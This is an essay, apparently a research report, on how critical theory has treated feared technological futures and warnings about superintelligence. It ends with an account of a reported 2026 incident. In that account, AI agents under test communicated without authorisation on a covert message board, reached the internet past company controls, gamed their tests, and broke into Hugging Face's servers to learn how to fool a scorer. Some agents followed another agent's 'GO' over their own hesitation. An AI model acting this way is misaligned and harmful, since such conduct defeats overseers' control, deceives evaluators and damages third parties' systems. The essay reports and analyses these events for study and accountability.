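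The catastrophe headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Compared with the control group, ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, whereas they should have fallen if fear of extinction displaced other worries. The rise in the third experiment was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In all groups of that experiment, people considered present harms more likely than catastrophe.

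In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the distraction argument predicts. After the correction, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. In the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one chosen at random, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from zero.

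Hoes does not seem to have wanted to help the people who issue the warnings. A writer who welcomed her finding complained, in the LessWrong forum post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, that she had called their fears "sci-fi doom". In a University of Zurich press release, she said cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

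Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that want the public to take more interest in AI policy, give a different reason to doubt that talk of extinction is a distraction. They conclude that messages about extinction haven't mobilised the public in a lasting way, partly because people avoid thinking about death, while concern does rise when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Their evidence suggests that talk of extinction does little to distract people, at least among the general public.

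But the charge is mainly about people who have to choose between priorities, such as an editor with one free page, a foundation with a fixed budget or a minister with time for one AI bill. Hoes and Gilardi's participants read a few headlines once and could rate every danger as highly as they liked. No survey could detect the effect of an adviser in a senator's office, or of a young researcher who picks safety over labour rights because the grants are in safety. Measuring such effects would mean following budgets, careers and parliamentary time over several years, then estimating what would have happened without the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues mention that grants to AI ethics groups have continued, but those groups might have received more without the warnings.

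Government policy on AI has addressed both extreme risks and more ordinary harms. O'Sullivan complains that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI placed its strictest requirements on developers of very large models, and that Britain built its AI taskforce around extreme risks. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the same order dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs, and that Newsom signed laws against deepfakes in the same year he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks.

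President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, including its parts on civil rights and on very large models. A few weeks later, the summit that had been about AI safety in Britain in 2023 met in Paris as an "AI Action Summit". The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to Germany's free-market liberals, describes this as a shift away from a focus on risk, and partly attributes it to a backlash against warnings of superintelligence that hadn't come true. If those warnings had been crowding out action on present harms, the backlash should have made room for it. In Washington, at least, action on both present harms and future risks lost ground, so politicians who want fewer rules for AI seem to be a bigger obstacle to protecting people from harmful hiring software than Bostrom's warnings are.

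### Forecasts that attract money

The critics' best reply is that a forecast of superintelligence can be what Geuss calls a self-fulfilling belief, helping to cause what it predicts, as a forecast of a bank failure can. O'Sullivan says that money flows to whoever is building AGI, other kinds of AI are left short of funding, and researchers who might have worked on something else join the laboratories. The future then narrows to fit the prediction, "not because the prediction was accurate, but because it commanded resources".

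Belsunces Gonçalves explains how venture capital encourages talk of superintelligence. Venture capitalists make their money on a few enormous successes, so they look for companies that might transform everything and encourage founders to promise as much. There can be no facts yet about a machine that doesn't exist, so founders offer "sociotechnical fictions", such as scenarios, prototypes and white papers that present the machine as though it were nearly here. Investors fund these companies, and the money leads to real advances, which make the next promise more believable. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and in April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion more, explicitly for research towards AGI.

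Warnings can have the same effect. In 2014 Musk said that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat and recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter. The following year he helped found OpenAI, which was supposed to make AGI safe for everyone and became one of the main competitors in the race to build it. Former OpenAI staff then founded Anthropic, which promised to be more careful and became another competitor. Theorists who took up the 1968 critique of futurology would expect this, and people who publish warnings should worry about it more than they do.

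The reply is awkward for critics who also think superintelligence is impossible, because money can speed up only what is possible. For decades chip makers treated Gordon Moore's 1965 forecast, that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, as a schedule, and they kept to it by spending heavily. But they couldn't shrink transistors below the size physics allows, and progress slowed as they approached that limit. Likewise, forecasts of superintelligence can be self-fulfilling only if people can build it, in which case the forecasts are dangerous because they may come true. If people can't build it, the money spent trying may still do harm.

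A critic can avoid this difficulty by saying that the forecasts instead concentrate most of the world's computing power in a few companies that are used to answering to no one. This is O'Sullivan's real fear, and it could come true without superintelligence. It gives him good reason to oppose the spending, but it leaves open whether the companies might also build superintelligence.

### The belief that it is only hype

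Geuss's tests work equally well on the opposite belief, that superintelligence is only hype. Critics seldom apply them to it.

Scepticism about superintelligence is no freer from self-interest. Some sceptics study bias and surveillance, and compete with safety researchers for grants and headlines. Some teach literature or philosophy, and would not welcome a machine that could do their work. Others work for AI companies. In 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved our full attention and that he doubted the more futuristic predictions. The following year Meta set up a division called Superintelligence Labs. None of this shows that the sceptics are wrong, because a belief's origins don't determine whether it is true, as with Bostrom and his funders.

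The belief that superintelligence is a fairy tale also serves people whom its left-wing holders don't mean to help. If it's true, companies don't need to test for superintelligence, insure against it or slow down, and a governor can veto a bill like California's with a clear conscience. Belsunces Gonçalves recalls that tobacco and oil companies manufactured doubt about science to delay regulation, and uses this to explain why companies exaggerate AGI. But manufacturing doubt better describes what a company would do if it wanted people to stop worrying.

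Critics disagree about where the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen stand on existential risk. Bareis and colleagues say the two helped bring it to the centre of American policy. Belsunces Gonçalves lists them among the opponents or sceptics of regulation, which fits them better. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) treats existential risk as one of the ideas that hold technology back, and Thiel, according to Loi and colleagues, worries more about a world government that would stifle innovation than about runaway machines. Both men profit from boasts about AI's power without needing warnings about its dangers. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation also calls fear of superintelligence an ideological distraction, in nearly the same words as critics on the left.

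Whether superintelligence is only hype depends on what "only" means. The subject clearly attracts hype, and it is reasonable to claim that superintelligence is many years away. But people can exaggerate something real. Investors in the railway mania of the 1840s lost fortunes on absurd promises, and Britain still got its railways. To show that superintelligence is only hype, a critic has to show that the arguments for it fail, and pointing to the money behind them is not enough.

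People who hold this belief also sometimes make one of the mistakes Geuss lists. Westerstrand and colleagues write that "our own politics, policies, economics, and law are firmly in control of technology". They mean to correct people who think that technology runs itself. But people control a technology only as long as they keep passing laws, paying inspectors and enforcing the rules, and they may stop. Anyone who describes control as a settled fact mistakes a social achievement for something permanent, which is a form of reification.

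Several critics have found problems with their own side's charge of hype. The historian Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and inflates it. UMBAU's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype* applies the word to journalists who repeated the dramatic claims of the 2023 pause letter. It could also apply to critics who describe a few philosophers and their donors as the architects of one of the century's great ideological campaigns. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* draws a comparison with fascists who praise free speech while banning books. Pointing out the contradiction doesn't trouble them, because they want power and were never trying to be consistent. Similarly, a company that replaces its staff with software doesn't need the software to be superintelligent, and showing that its advertising was exaggerated will not change its decision.

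## How has critical theory treated other feared futures?

Critical theorists have written about automation, nuclear war, ecological collapse and genetic enhancement, sometimes before the harm had happened and once before the technology existed. Distrust of determinism and futurology is therefore not enough to keep them away from a feared future.

### Automation

Friedrich Pollock, the Institute's economist and Horkheimer's friend since youth, studied automation in the United States in 1955 and published *Automation* the following year. He worked mainly from other people's research, and his bibliography lists 221 American publications. Much of the technology already existed. Car makers in Detroit had linked machine tools so that parts passed from one to the next without anyone touching them. Remmling's *Automation als technisches und soziales Problem* describes a computer at the London firm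 Lyons that worked out and printed payslips for 15,000 employees in six hours, replacing 37 clerks.

Pollock thought that a market economy dominated by automation could come to resemble an army. A small economic "general staff" would sit at the top and use computers to track exactly what the economy was doing. An officer corps of engineers, administrators and experts in handling people would rank below it, followed by skilled workers who looked after the machines. Everyone else would mostly provide services to this minority, and propaganda and a growing supply of goods would keep them content.

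In passages Homs quotes in *La pesadilla del marxismo tradicional*, Pollock says these changes will undoubtedly come unless people take energetic countermeasures in time. He feared that market forces, left alone, could do more damage than the crisis of the 1930s. But he thought automation could help end poverty if it followed a long-term plan, which governments could draw up using the same computers.

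This is a conditional forecast, and Pollock's explanation of why automation would spread is close to Dafoe's. Pollock said that competition between firms and the arms race between states were driving it irresistibly. If this reasoning is determinist when applied to AI, it is also determinist when the Institute's own economist applies it to automation. Homs criticises Pollock, but for treating technology as a neutral tool that capitalists happened to have picked up. So the first generation's most detailed technological forecast came from a theorist with little attachment to social shaping.

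The people warning about automation were mostly on the left. Remmling mentions American trade unions, West German Social Democrats and the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had founded cybernetics. Employers tended to say that nothing unusual was happening, and the Social Democrat Carlo Schmid accused them of campaigning to make the danger look harmless. But Kidron (1956), in *Automation*, complained that some British union leaders were telling workers that automation would come gradually and wouldn't affect them much. By 1957, Remmling wrote, people who raised the subject no longer had to fear being taken for readers of science fiction.

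Marcuse (1964), in *One-Dimensional Man*, was more hopeful about technology but more pessimistic about society. He thought technology would stop being an instrument of domination if machines could meet everyone's vital needs while people worked only a "marginal" amount of time. But he also thought advanced industrial society was organised to prevent this, partly by making workers too comfortable to want it. His evidence came from union reports, sociology such as Daniel Bell's, popular journalism, and what anyone could learn from an hour of television or radio a day. He described his argument as a projection of tendencies that offered "some hypotheses, nothing more".

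Automation did not bring mass unemployment in the 1960s. The Marxist writer Mattick (1962) had already pointed out that machines had always displaced workers without stopping the work force from growing. He also described the fear that automation differed so much in degree from earlier machinery that it was different in kind, which is what many people now say about AI. According to The New York Review of Books, the American economy was already booming when Congress appointed a commission on automation in August 1964. Commentary's *Automation and the State* explains that some industries did lose jobs because their productivity rose just fast enough to meet demand with fewer workers.

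Jacobin's *Friedrich Pollock Is a Crucial Guide to the Rise of Automation* (2023) calls Pollock's analysis "highly prescient". That praise is generous to his account of unemployment but fairer to his account of hierarchy, since a small number of firms and engineers now run computer systems that most people use and few understand. Critical theorists have made little use of his analysis. *On the work of Friedrich Pollock* (2014), a post on the blog The Charnel-House, describes his book as virtually forgotten.

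### Nuclear war

In the 1950s people feared a nuclear war that could end humanity. Nuclear weapons had killed people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but a war on that scale had not happened. Physicists were prominent among those who warned of it. In 1957 eighteen leading West German nuclear scientists declared that they would take no part in making, testing or using nuclear weapons.

Adorno took the danger of nuclear war for granted but never made it a main subject. In *Negative Dialectics* (1966) he wrote that no universal history leads from savagery to humanity, but that one does lead "from the slingshot to the megaton bomb". He was answering philosophers, above all Hegel, who saw history as the progress of reason. Adorno thought the one thing that had plainly progressed was people's power to kill each other. His sentence describes the past but ends with a threat that hadn't yet been carried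 out, and he defined progress in response to that threat. In lectures of 1964 and 1965 he told students that progress now meant preventing total catastrophe.

Marcuse opens *One-Dimensional Man* by asking whether the threat of an atomic catastrophe "which could wipe out the human race" also protects the forces that sustain the danger. He thought efforts to prevent the catastrophe drew attention away from its causes in industrial society, and that a permanent enemy made it easy to present particular interests as everybody's. Critics now make nearly the same complaint about warnings of extinction by AI. But Marcuse never suggests that the bombs might not work, even as he asks whom the threat serves.

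The School's political record on nuclear weapons is mixed. In 1958, when the West German government wanted nuclear weapons for its army, Habermas, then Adorno's assistant, supported the protests. Horkheimer thought him too radical and pressed Adorno to get rid of him.

The philosopher Günther Anders did far more. He had joined some of Horkheimer and Adorno's discussions in Californian exile but never belonged to the School. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956) he argued that people can now make things whose effects they can't imagine. An airman can kill thousands of people but can picture perhaps ten of them dead and mourn one at most. Anders concluded that people had a duty to stretch their imagination until they could grasp the effects of what they made. He also denied that the bomb was a means to an end, because using it could destroy every end anyone might have. He visited Hiroshima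 and spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons. He said that those who warned of the apocalypse did so only to be proved wrong.

Anders did not estimate how likely nuclear war was, or when it would come. He thought the possibility was enough to act on, an approach that lets a theorist warn of a catastrophe without practising futurology. Hecker (2018), in *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, treats Anders, Martin Heidegger and Hannah Arendt as forerunners of today's research on threats to human survival. Critical theorists and researchers in that field take little interest in each other's work. According to Hecker, the researchers seldom draw on history or political theory, and so believe they are almost alone with their worries. Bostrom, for instance, wrote in 2009 that recent years had seen only three serious books and one major paper on the subject.

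Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that seems a poor reason to call Anders mistaken, because he was describing what people had become able to do.

### Ecological collapse

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) presented the results of a computer model linking population, food, industrial output, natural resources and pollution. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included Donella and Dennis Meadows built the model and ran it several times with different assumptions. In the best-known run, in which growth continued as before, the curves climbed and then fell steeply before 2100. Seefried (2023), in *Geschichte der Zukunft*, calls the study a warning forecast. It presented collapse as unavoidable unless people fundamentally changed their behaviour, and the group published it to encourage that change.

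In 1972 people could see smog and dirty rivers, but the collapse described in *The Limits to Growth* existed only in a computer model. The left also found it hard to trust the people issuing the warning. *The Limits to Growth* was a report to the Club of Rome, co-founded by the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei, and the Volkswagen Foundation had paid for it. The report relied on the kind of computer modelling that the critics of 1968 had attacked, and Seefried quotes its claim that a computer could trace the behaviour of the world system "without error".

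Enzensberger, whose magazine had published Koch's attack on futurology, replied in 1973 with *Zur Kritik der politischen Ökologie*. Much of the essay is ideology critique. He noted that factory towns had been filthy and dangerous since the early nineteenth century, but people began to speak of an ecological crisis only when the dirt reached middle-class districts. He disliked the popular image of the earth as a spaceship because it hides the difference between the people on the bridge and those in the engine room. He also noted that firms could profit from cleaning up pollution as well as from causing it.

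Enzensberger then accused other left-wing critics of stopping once they had shown whose interests the warnings served. He argued that the warnings might still be true, and that if they were, capitalism had perhaps already destroyed the conditions for the society Marx hoped for. He warned against using Marxism as "a talisman against the demands of reality". Enzensberger was a poet and essayist outside the School, though he had learned a great deal from Adorno.

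Habermas accepted a version of the danger in the same year. In *Legitimationsprobleme im Spätkapitalismus* (1973) he argued that growth has a physical limit, even on optimistic assumptions about resources and technology. If growth requires more and more energy, and all the energy people use ends up as heat, the earth must eventually become too warm. He added that a capitalist society could hardly choose to limit growth without giving up its organising principle. Habermas saw no difficulty in combining this argument from physics with one from social theory.

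Later critical theorists had far better evidence, mostly about carbon dioxide, which proved a more urgent problem than waste heat. Nancy Fraser's *Cannibal Capitalism* (2022) accepts climate scientists' findings and explains why companies treat nature as free and inexhaustible. Fraser did not have to redo the physicists' work or trust the Club of Rome, because by then many scientists with no connection to the club had reached similar conclusions.

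It is hard to say whether the 1972 forecast came true, partly because governments and environmental campaigners acted on it, as Seefried notes. Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, found in 2008 that thirty years of data fairly closely matched the run in which growth continued as before. But in that run the collapse comes later in this century, so the data couldn't yet show whether it would happen.

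### Genetic enhancement

Habermas's *Die Zukunft der menschlichen Natur* (2001) is the clearest case of a critical theorist reasoning about a technology that nobody had. Doctors could already create several embryos outside the body, test them for certain hereditary diseases and implant a healthy one, but they could not design a child with a better memory or a talent for music. Churches and disability organisations in Germany opposed embryo testing, and parliament was debating whether scientists could import embryonic stem cells.

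Habermas worried about "liberal eugenics", in which parents choose their children's traits as customers, and not about a government breeding programme. He expected the line between preventing illness and improving healthy children to be hard to maintain once testing became routine. He thought treatment could be justified for very serious diseases, because parents may reasonably assume that the child would later agree to it, but they cannot assume that a child would agree to being made musical.

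One objection is that parents already shape their children, for example by making them practise the piano for ten years. Habermas replied that a teenager can argue with her parents about the piano and reject what they wanted for her, but she can't contest their choice of her genes in this way. If she learned that they had chosen her traits, she might no longer be able to see herself as the sole author of her life. Her relationship with the people who designed her could also never be equal, because she and they could never exchange roles.

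Another objection is that genes don't determine what people do, so a girl designed for music can still become a plumber. Habermas thought this missed his point, that someone else's intention had shaped her body before she could object. His argument rests partly on a prediction about how such people would understand themselves. No such people existed in 2001 to confirm it, and some might turn out not to mind. He made the prediction anyway, because he thought society should decide before the techniques arrived and people got used to them.

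Companies in the United States now sell tests that rank embryos by their genetic risk of disease and, in some cases, by predicted intelligence. The expected gains in intelligence are small, but parents are choosing embryos as customers, much as Habermas feared.

In the same book, Habermas briefly mentions engineers who imagine robots so advanced that flesh-and-blood humans become an outdated model. He leaves open whether this is raving or a serious forecast, and uses it only as an example of how people's understanding of their own species might change. This seems to be about as close as any leading critical theorist has come to discussing superintelligence. Neither enhancement nor these robots existed, but Habermas reasoned about enhancement and not about the robots.

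### When do critical theorists reason about the future?

The table sets out what there was to see in each case, and adds superintelligence at the time of Bostrom's book and now.

| Feared future | Did the technology exist? | Was the harm visible? | Who was warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, 1956 | In part | Some lost jobs, no mass unemployment | Unions, Social Democrats, Wiener |
| Nuclear war, 1950s and 1960s | Yes | Two destroyed cities, no world war | Physicists, peace campaigners |
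| Ecological collapse, 1972 | Yes | Pollution, no collapse | Club of Rome, environmental campaigners |
| Genetic enhancement, 2001 | No, only embryo testing | No | Churches, disability organisations |
| Superintelligence, 2014 | No, only narrow programs | No | Philosophers, some scientists and investors |
| Superintelligence, 2026 | No, but agentic AI does | Break-ins by AI agents, no catastrophe | Many scientists, heads of AI companies |

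Critical theorists will evidently discuss a danger before the technology is finished or anyone has been harmed, since Habermas did. The warning doesn't have to come from their own political side, although that helps. The left was suspicious of the Club of Rome, but Enzensberger and Habermas both took up the danger it warned of within about a year.

In all four cases, an early form of the technology was in use, so theorists could point to a tendency rather than a bare possibility. People were also arguing in public about what to do, in wage negotiations, street protests or parliament. And the theorists could explain the danger with concepts they already had. For Pollock and Habermas, the danger was that some people would gain power over others, and for Adorno, that a society's technical skill had outgrown its ability to govern itself.

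Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and because theorists wrote about all of them, they cannot show how many other feared futures the tradition ignored. The writers were also very different, and Habermas may have taken up genetics only because German politicians were arguing about it that year.

By these standards, critical theory's silence on superintelligence in 2014 is easy to understand. Programs could recognise images and had learned to play simple video games, but companies weren't giving them long tasks to carry out in the world. The step from there to superintelligence was much longer than the step from testing embryos to designing them. No parliament was considering a bill on the subject, and Bostrom wrote mostly about what a machine would do rather than who would own it.

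Much of this had changed by 2026. Companies sell AI agents, some of which broke into other organisations' computers during tests that summer. Legislators have voted on bills about catastrophic risk, and heads of AI companies have publicly discussed slowing down. The race between companies is also the sort of thing critical theorists have long explained, and Pollock's general staff describes fairly well the few people who decide what the largest systems may do.

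Pollock's theory fits less well if the machines stop obeying the general staff, because in his forecast, as in Habermas's, technology always carries out someone's will. The ecological case is a better precedent. Habermas and Fraser could explain how companies and governments cause warming that none of them intends or fully controls, while leaving the behaviour of the atmosphere to scientists. A critical theorist could similarly explain the race to develop AI and leave the behaviour of the machines to computer scientists.

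Habermas wrote about ecological limits to growth in 1973 and about genetic engineering in 2001, before experts agreed on either. At the time, many economists dismissed *The Limits to Growth*, and nobody knew whether parents would ever be able to choose a child's talents. Experts also still disagree about whether superintelligence is possible or near, and AI researchers agree with one another far less than climate scientists do.

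## If technology is socially shaped, can an AI agent still act against its makers?

In Pollock's and Habermas's forecasts, machines always carry out somebody's will. The belief that society shapes technology seems to support this. If a company designs an AI agent for its own purposes, whatever the agent does seems to be the company's doing, and a story about machines escaping their makers looks like another case of reification. This may be critical theorists' best reason for avoiding superintelligence. Andrew Feenberg, a student of Marcuse, has given critical theory's fullest account of how society shapes technology.

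### Who decides what a boiler is?

In *Democratic Rationalization*, Feenberg draws on sociologists who found that technical requirements usually leave engineers with several workable designs, and that people choose among them according to their interests. The early bicycle is a standard example. Sportsmen rode bicycles with a high front wheel, which were fast but unstable. People who wanted transport preferred two wheels of equal size, which were safer but duller to ride. Both kinds were in use for years. The high wheeler served a different purpose from the modern bicycle, though today it looks like a clumsy first attempt at one.

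Engineers build people's choices into specifications, such as the thickness of a wall or the quality of a metal, and later generations take those choices for technical necessities. Feenberg calls this the "technical code" of the object, and his example is the boilers of American steamboats. The boilers often blew up when they were old or when crews pushed them too hard. After several bad accidents in 1816, the city of Philadelphia asked experts how to design safer ones, and in 1837 the Franklin Institute gave Congress a study with recommendations. Boilermakers and shipowners resisted, and Congress hesitated to interfere with private property. It passed effective laws only in 1852, by which time steamboat accidents had killed 5,000 people.

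Boiler accidents fell sharply once the law required thicker walls and safety valves. Feenberg argues that if technical knowledge had determined the design, nobody would have needed a law. Shipowners could argue that passengers seemed to accept the risk, since they kept travelling in growing numbers. Politicians could answer that voters supported them when they demanded safety. After Congress settled the matter, people regarded a boiler with thin walls as a bad boiler. They stopped thinking of thick walls as an extra cost, just as people today don't think of brakes as an extra cost on a car.

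Feenberg draws a political lesson from such cases. When owners say that technology or competition makes a reform impossible, they may only be describing the current code. In 1844 Sir James Graham, speaking for British factory owners, warned Parliament that limiting the hours of women and children would be fatal in the "close race of competition" with foreign manufacturers. Parliament imposed limits anyway, and the factories adapted. Executives who say they cannot slow down because a rival will get there first are making Graham's argument.

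### Machines that seem to run themselves

Feenberg also studied computers, beginning with the Minitel, a terminal that the French telephone company designed to give its subscribers access to databases. The company made it look like part of the telephone so that it wouldn't frighten people as office equipment might. Some subscribers concluded that they should be able to talk to each other on it, and many used it mainly for anonymous chat, in search of company or sex, which the engineers hadn't planned. Feenberg concludes that users help to decide what a technology is. Computers keep getting faster, but nobody can tell from their speed what they are for, and he thinks engineers have no special competence to decide.

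The chapter on computers in Feenberg's *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991) includes sections on artificial intelligence and "the myth of automatism". The book's introduction explains why he distrusts the idea that machines run themselves. He rejects both the common view that technologies are neutral tools and the opposite view, which he finds in Heidegger and the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, that technology is an independent force remaking the whole of society. But he thinks Heidegger and Ellul noticed something real. When families replace dinner at home with fast food, they lose a daily ritual that nobody decided to abolish. Machines haven't "taken over", he says, but people who choose to use them make many cultural choices without knowing it.

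The revised edition, *Transforming Technology* (Feenberg, 2002), explains why people nevertheless see machinery as self-propelling. Capitalism separates workers from the machines they work with, so the machines seem to have a momentum of their own. People then generalise this experience into technological determinism. On this account, automatism is an illusion with a social cause. Because Feenberg's explanation concerns technology as a whole, it can show why people wrongly believe that progress has a will of its own, but it can't rule out that a particular program will do something its owner tried to prevent.

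Feenberg developed his view partly against Habermas. In a talk, *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, he complains that Habermas and Heidegger both treat technology as having a single essence, and so can't distinguish better designs from worse ones. On their account, technology "rigidifies into destiny" and reformers can only adjust its borders. On Habermas's view, citizens might debate whether software should judge claims for sickness benefit, but would leave its design to engineers. Feenberg would have them debate the design too, including when the software must stop and ask a person. His approach suits AI agents better, because an agent's safety depends mostly on its design and training. He now calls his position critical constructivism, and in *Critical Constructivism* he lists the Frankfurt School and science and technology studies among its sources.

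### The people behind the machine

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman became known in the 1980s for watching people at Xerox struggle with a photocopier that gave instructions. They took its messages as replies to whatever they were doing, although the copier could detect only a few events, such as a pressed button. Her *Agencies in Technology Design* examines how the capacity to act arises between people and machines. Its motto is a line by the philosopher Karen Barad, who denies that agency is an attribute. On this view, asking how much agency an AI system has by itself makes little sense, because the system acts only as part of an arrangement that includes its builders, its users and the people who supplied its data.

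Suchman (2023), in *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, asks how people came to treat AI as a single thing, even as they argue about it. She links this habit to money, because a stable picture of AI makes it easier to invest in the techniques sold under that name. Berry makes a similar complaint about engineers who say that models "understand".

The objection is strongest when a company has something to hide. If a bank clerk tells a customer that "the system" refused her loan, she has nobody to argue with, even though somebody at the bank chose which facts about her the system would use and how many bad debts the bank would tolerate. An executive who says that "the AI" deleted a customer's files hides the company's decisions in the same way, on a larger scale.

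Suchman is right that machines act within human arrangements, but the people in those arrangements can still lose control of part of them. For example, breeders shape a guard dog's temperament, a trainer teaches it to attack, and an owner puts it behind a gate, but the dog may still bite the postman while the owner shouts at it to stop.

### Origin, responsibility and control

The dog example raises three separate questions: where the dog's conduct comes from, who is responsible for the bite, and whether anybody can predict what the dog will do and stop it. People who discuss AI often answer one of these and believe they have answered them all.

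Social shaping explains where a technology comes from, and it helps a great deal with responsibility because it traces the machine back to the people who made decisions about it. Different choices would have produced different conduct, but that doesn't mean people can control the machine once it exists. American legislators could have made boilers safer in 1837. But passengers on a boat in 1840 couldn't make the boiler hold by understanding the politics behind it, and Congress couldn't vote to change the pressure at which a given piece of iron gives way.

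AI agents are harder still to control, because their makers determine the design less directly. A boilermaker knew how thick his boiler's walls were. Engineers who train an agent choose the data, tasks and rewards, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers inside the system until it scores well. Nobody specifies the resulting behaviour, or can reliably work it out from the numbers. In Feenberg's cases, groups of people choose among designs they can see, whereas the engineers choose a procedure that may select behaviours they never imagined.

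An agent can also respond to attempts to stop it. Unlike a boiler fitted with a safety valve, a system trained to reach a goal by many routes may try another route when somebody blocks one. In this report, an agent acts against its makers when it keeps finding ways to do what they have forbidden or plainly would forbid.

Knowing where an agent's conduct comes from helps people control it, because they can see what to change, but they still have to find out whether the change works. The Decoder reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, wants independent investigators to ask whether misbehaviour came from particular training runs and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably remove the cause. A company might trace misbehaviour precisely to its training and still have no remedy. It might also switch off a system without understanding it.

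Losing control of an AI agent does not excuse its makers either. The common law has long held people who keep tigers liable for the damage the animals do, even if the keepers were careful, because nobody can be sure of controlling a tiger.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI and a team of outside researchers both published accounts on 26 August.

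According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, while the company was training research models that it didn't intend to release. Many of the agents had no internet access or means of communicating. On 12 May one of them left a note in an internal service that supplied software to the agents, asking others for a missing file. Agents then used this service as a message board and as a way onto the internet. One internal team saw some of this in late May. By 4 July the agents had put so much load on the service that it failed. The security team closed one of the routes onto the internet and rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board, but the leaders handling the problem did not know the board existed. OpenAI then resumed its tests.

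OpenAI used these tests to learn how well its models could attack software. An agent had to break into a program and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible, though their writers hadn't realised it. Before July, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198.

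On 8 July, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the service, an agent stuck on an impossible task started a new board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files there over the next five days (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began in earnest on 11 July. They ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

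The agents wanted to pass the test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the required proof for any task without solving it. They had read a paper about the test and wrongly inferred that an automatic scorer would check how they got their answers. Most of those who gave a reason for attacking Hugging Face wanted to learn how this scorer worked in order to fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the operation gained them nothing.

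OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

### Where the conduct came from

Almost everything about the origin of the attack fits the theory of social shaping. OpenAI names four patterns in its models' behaviour: cheating for reward, persisting on tasks that seem impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents. It traces some of these to training. Over a training run that contributed to the main model, agents searched more and more often for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training rewarded them for it. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication spread from exercises in which it had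 taught agents to work together. People chose the rewards and exercises, and set impossible tasks without a safe way to give up.

Customers also want the persistence that drove the attack. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that observers expected OpenAI's next model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. A company that sells agents for long jobs has good commercial reasons to train them not to give up. A follower of Feenberg could call persistence part of the technical code of AI agents, a commercial preference that has come to look like a feature of intelligence.

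But nobody chose the message board. The agents did to OpenAI's software service roughly what French subscribers did to the Minitel, turning a tool for fetching things into one for talking. Feenberg welcomes such unplanned uses because the users who redefine a technology are people with interests that its designers ignored. His theory has no obvious place for users made by the company whose system they redefine.

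No one could have predicted each agent's conduct from its training, either. Agents running on the same model behaved differently when they found the board. Some wrote that the attack was clearly unethical and left. One agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset, but gave up the idea after another objected that this would be manipulating a real person. Another agent had paused because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in.

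### Who answers for it

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach begins with a sentence in which "OpenAI models" got round the company's controls, and later refers to dangerous actions "that no human directed". Critics who share Suchman's view will notice that the subject of the opening sentence is the models, not the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the same events with the company as the subject, saying that it missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI does admit in its account that it had left safeguards off and that the incident should never have happened.

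The objection applies better to the outside investigation. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control, and they spent six days on its premises. OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). One of the investigators explains that their remit excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own inquiry and its planned remedies (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The independent experts therefore studied why the agents acted as they did, leaving OpenAI to report on its own conduct.

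The three researchers disclosed that they took no payment but accepted free use of AI models, of which they used roughly $400,000 worth. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say that, apart from the removals they note, it took out nothing important to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues add in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that while drafting they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. An investigator with legal powers to demand documents would not have had this worry, which the researchers say affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions.

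### Whether anybody could have stopped it

OpenAI's evidence suggests that it could have made the attack less likely and detected it earlier. It later measured how often its model attacked infrastructure in the same kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI also has automatic monitors that read the reasoning agents write down as they work, but they weren't running during the original tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

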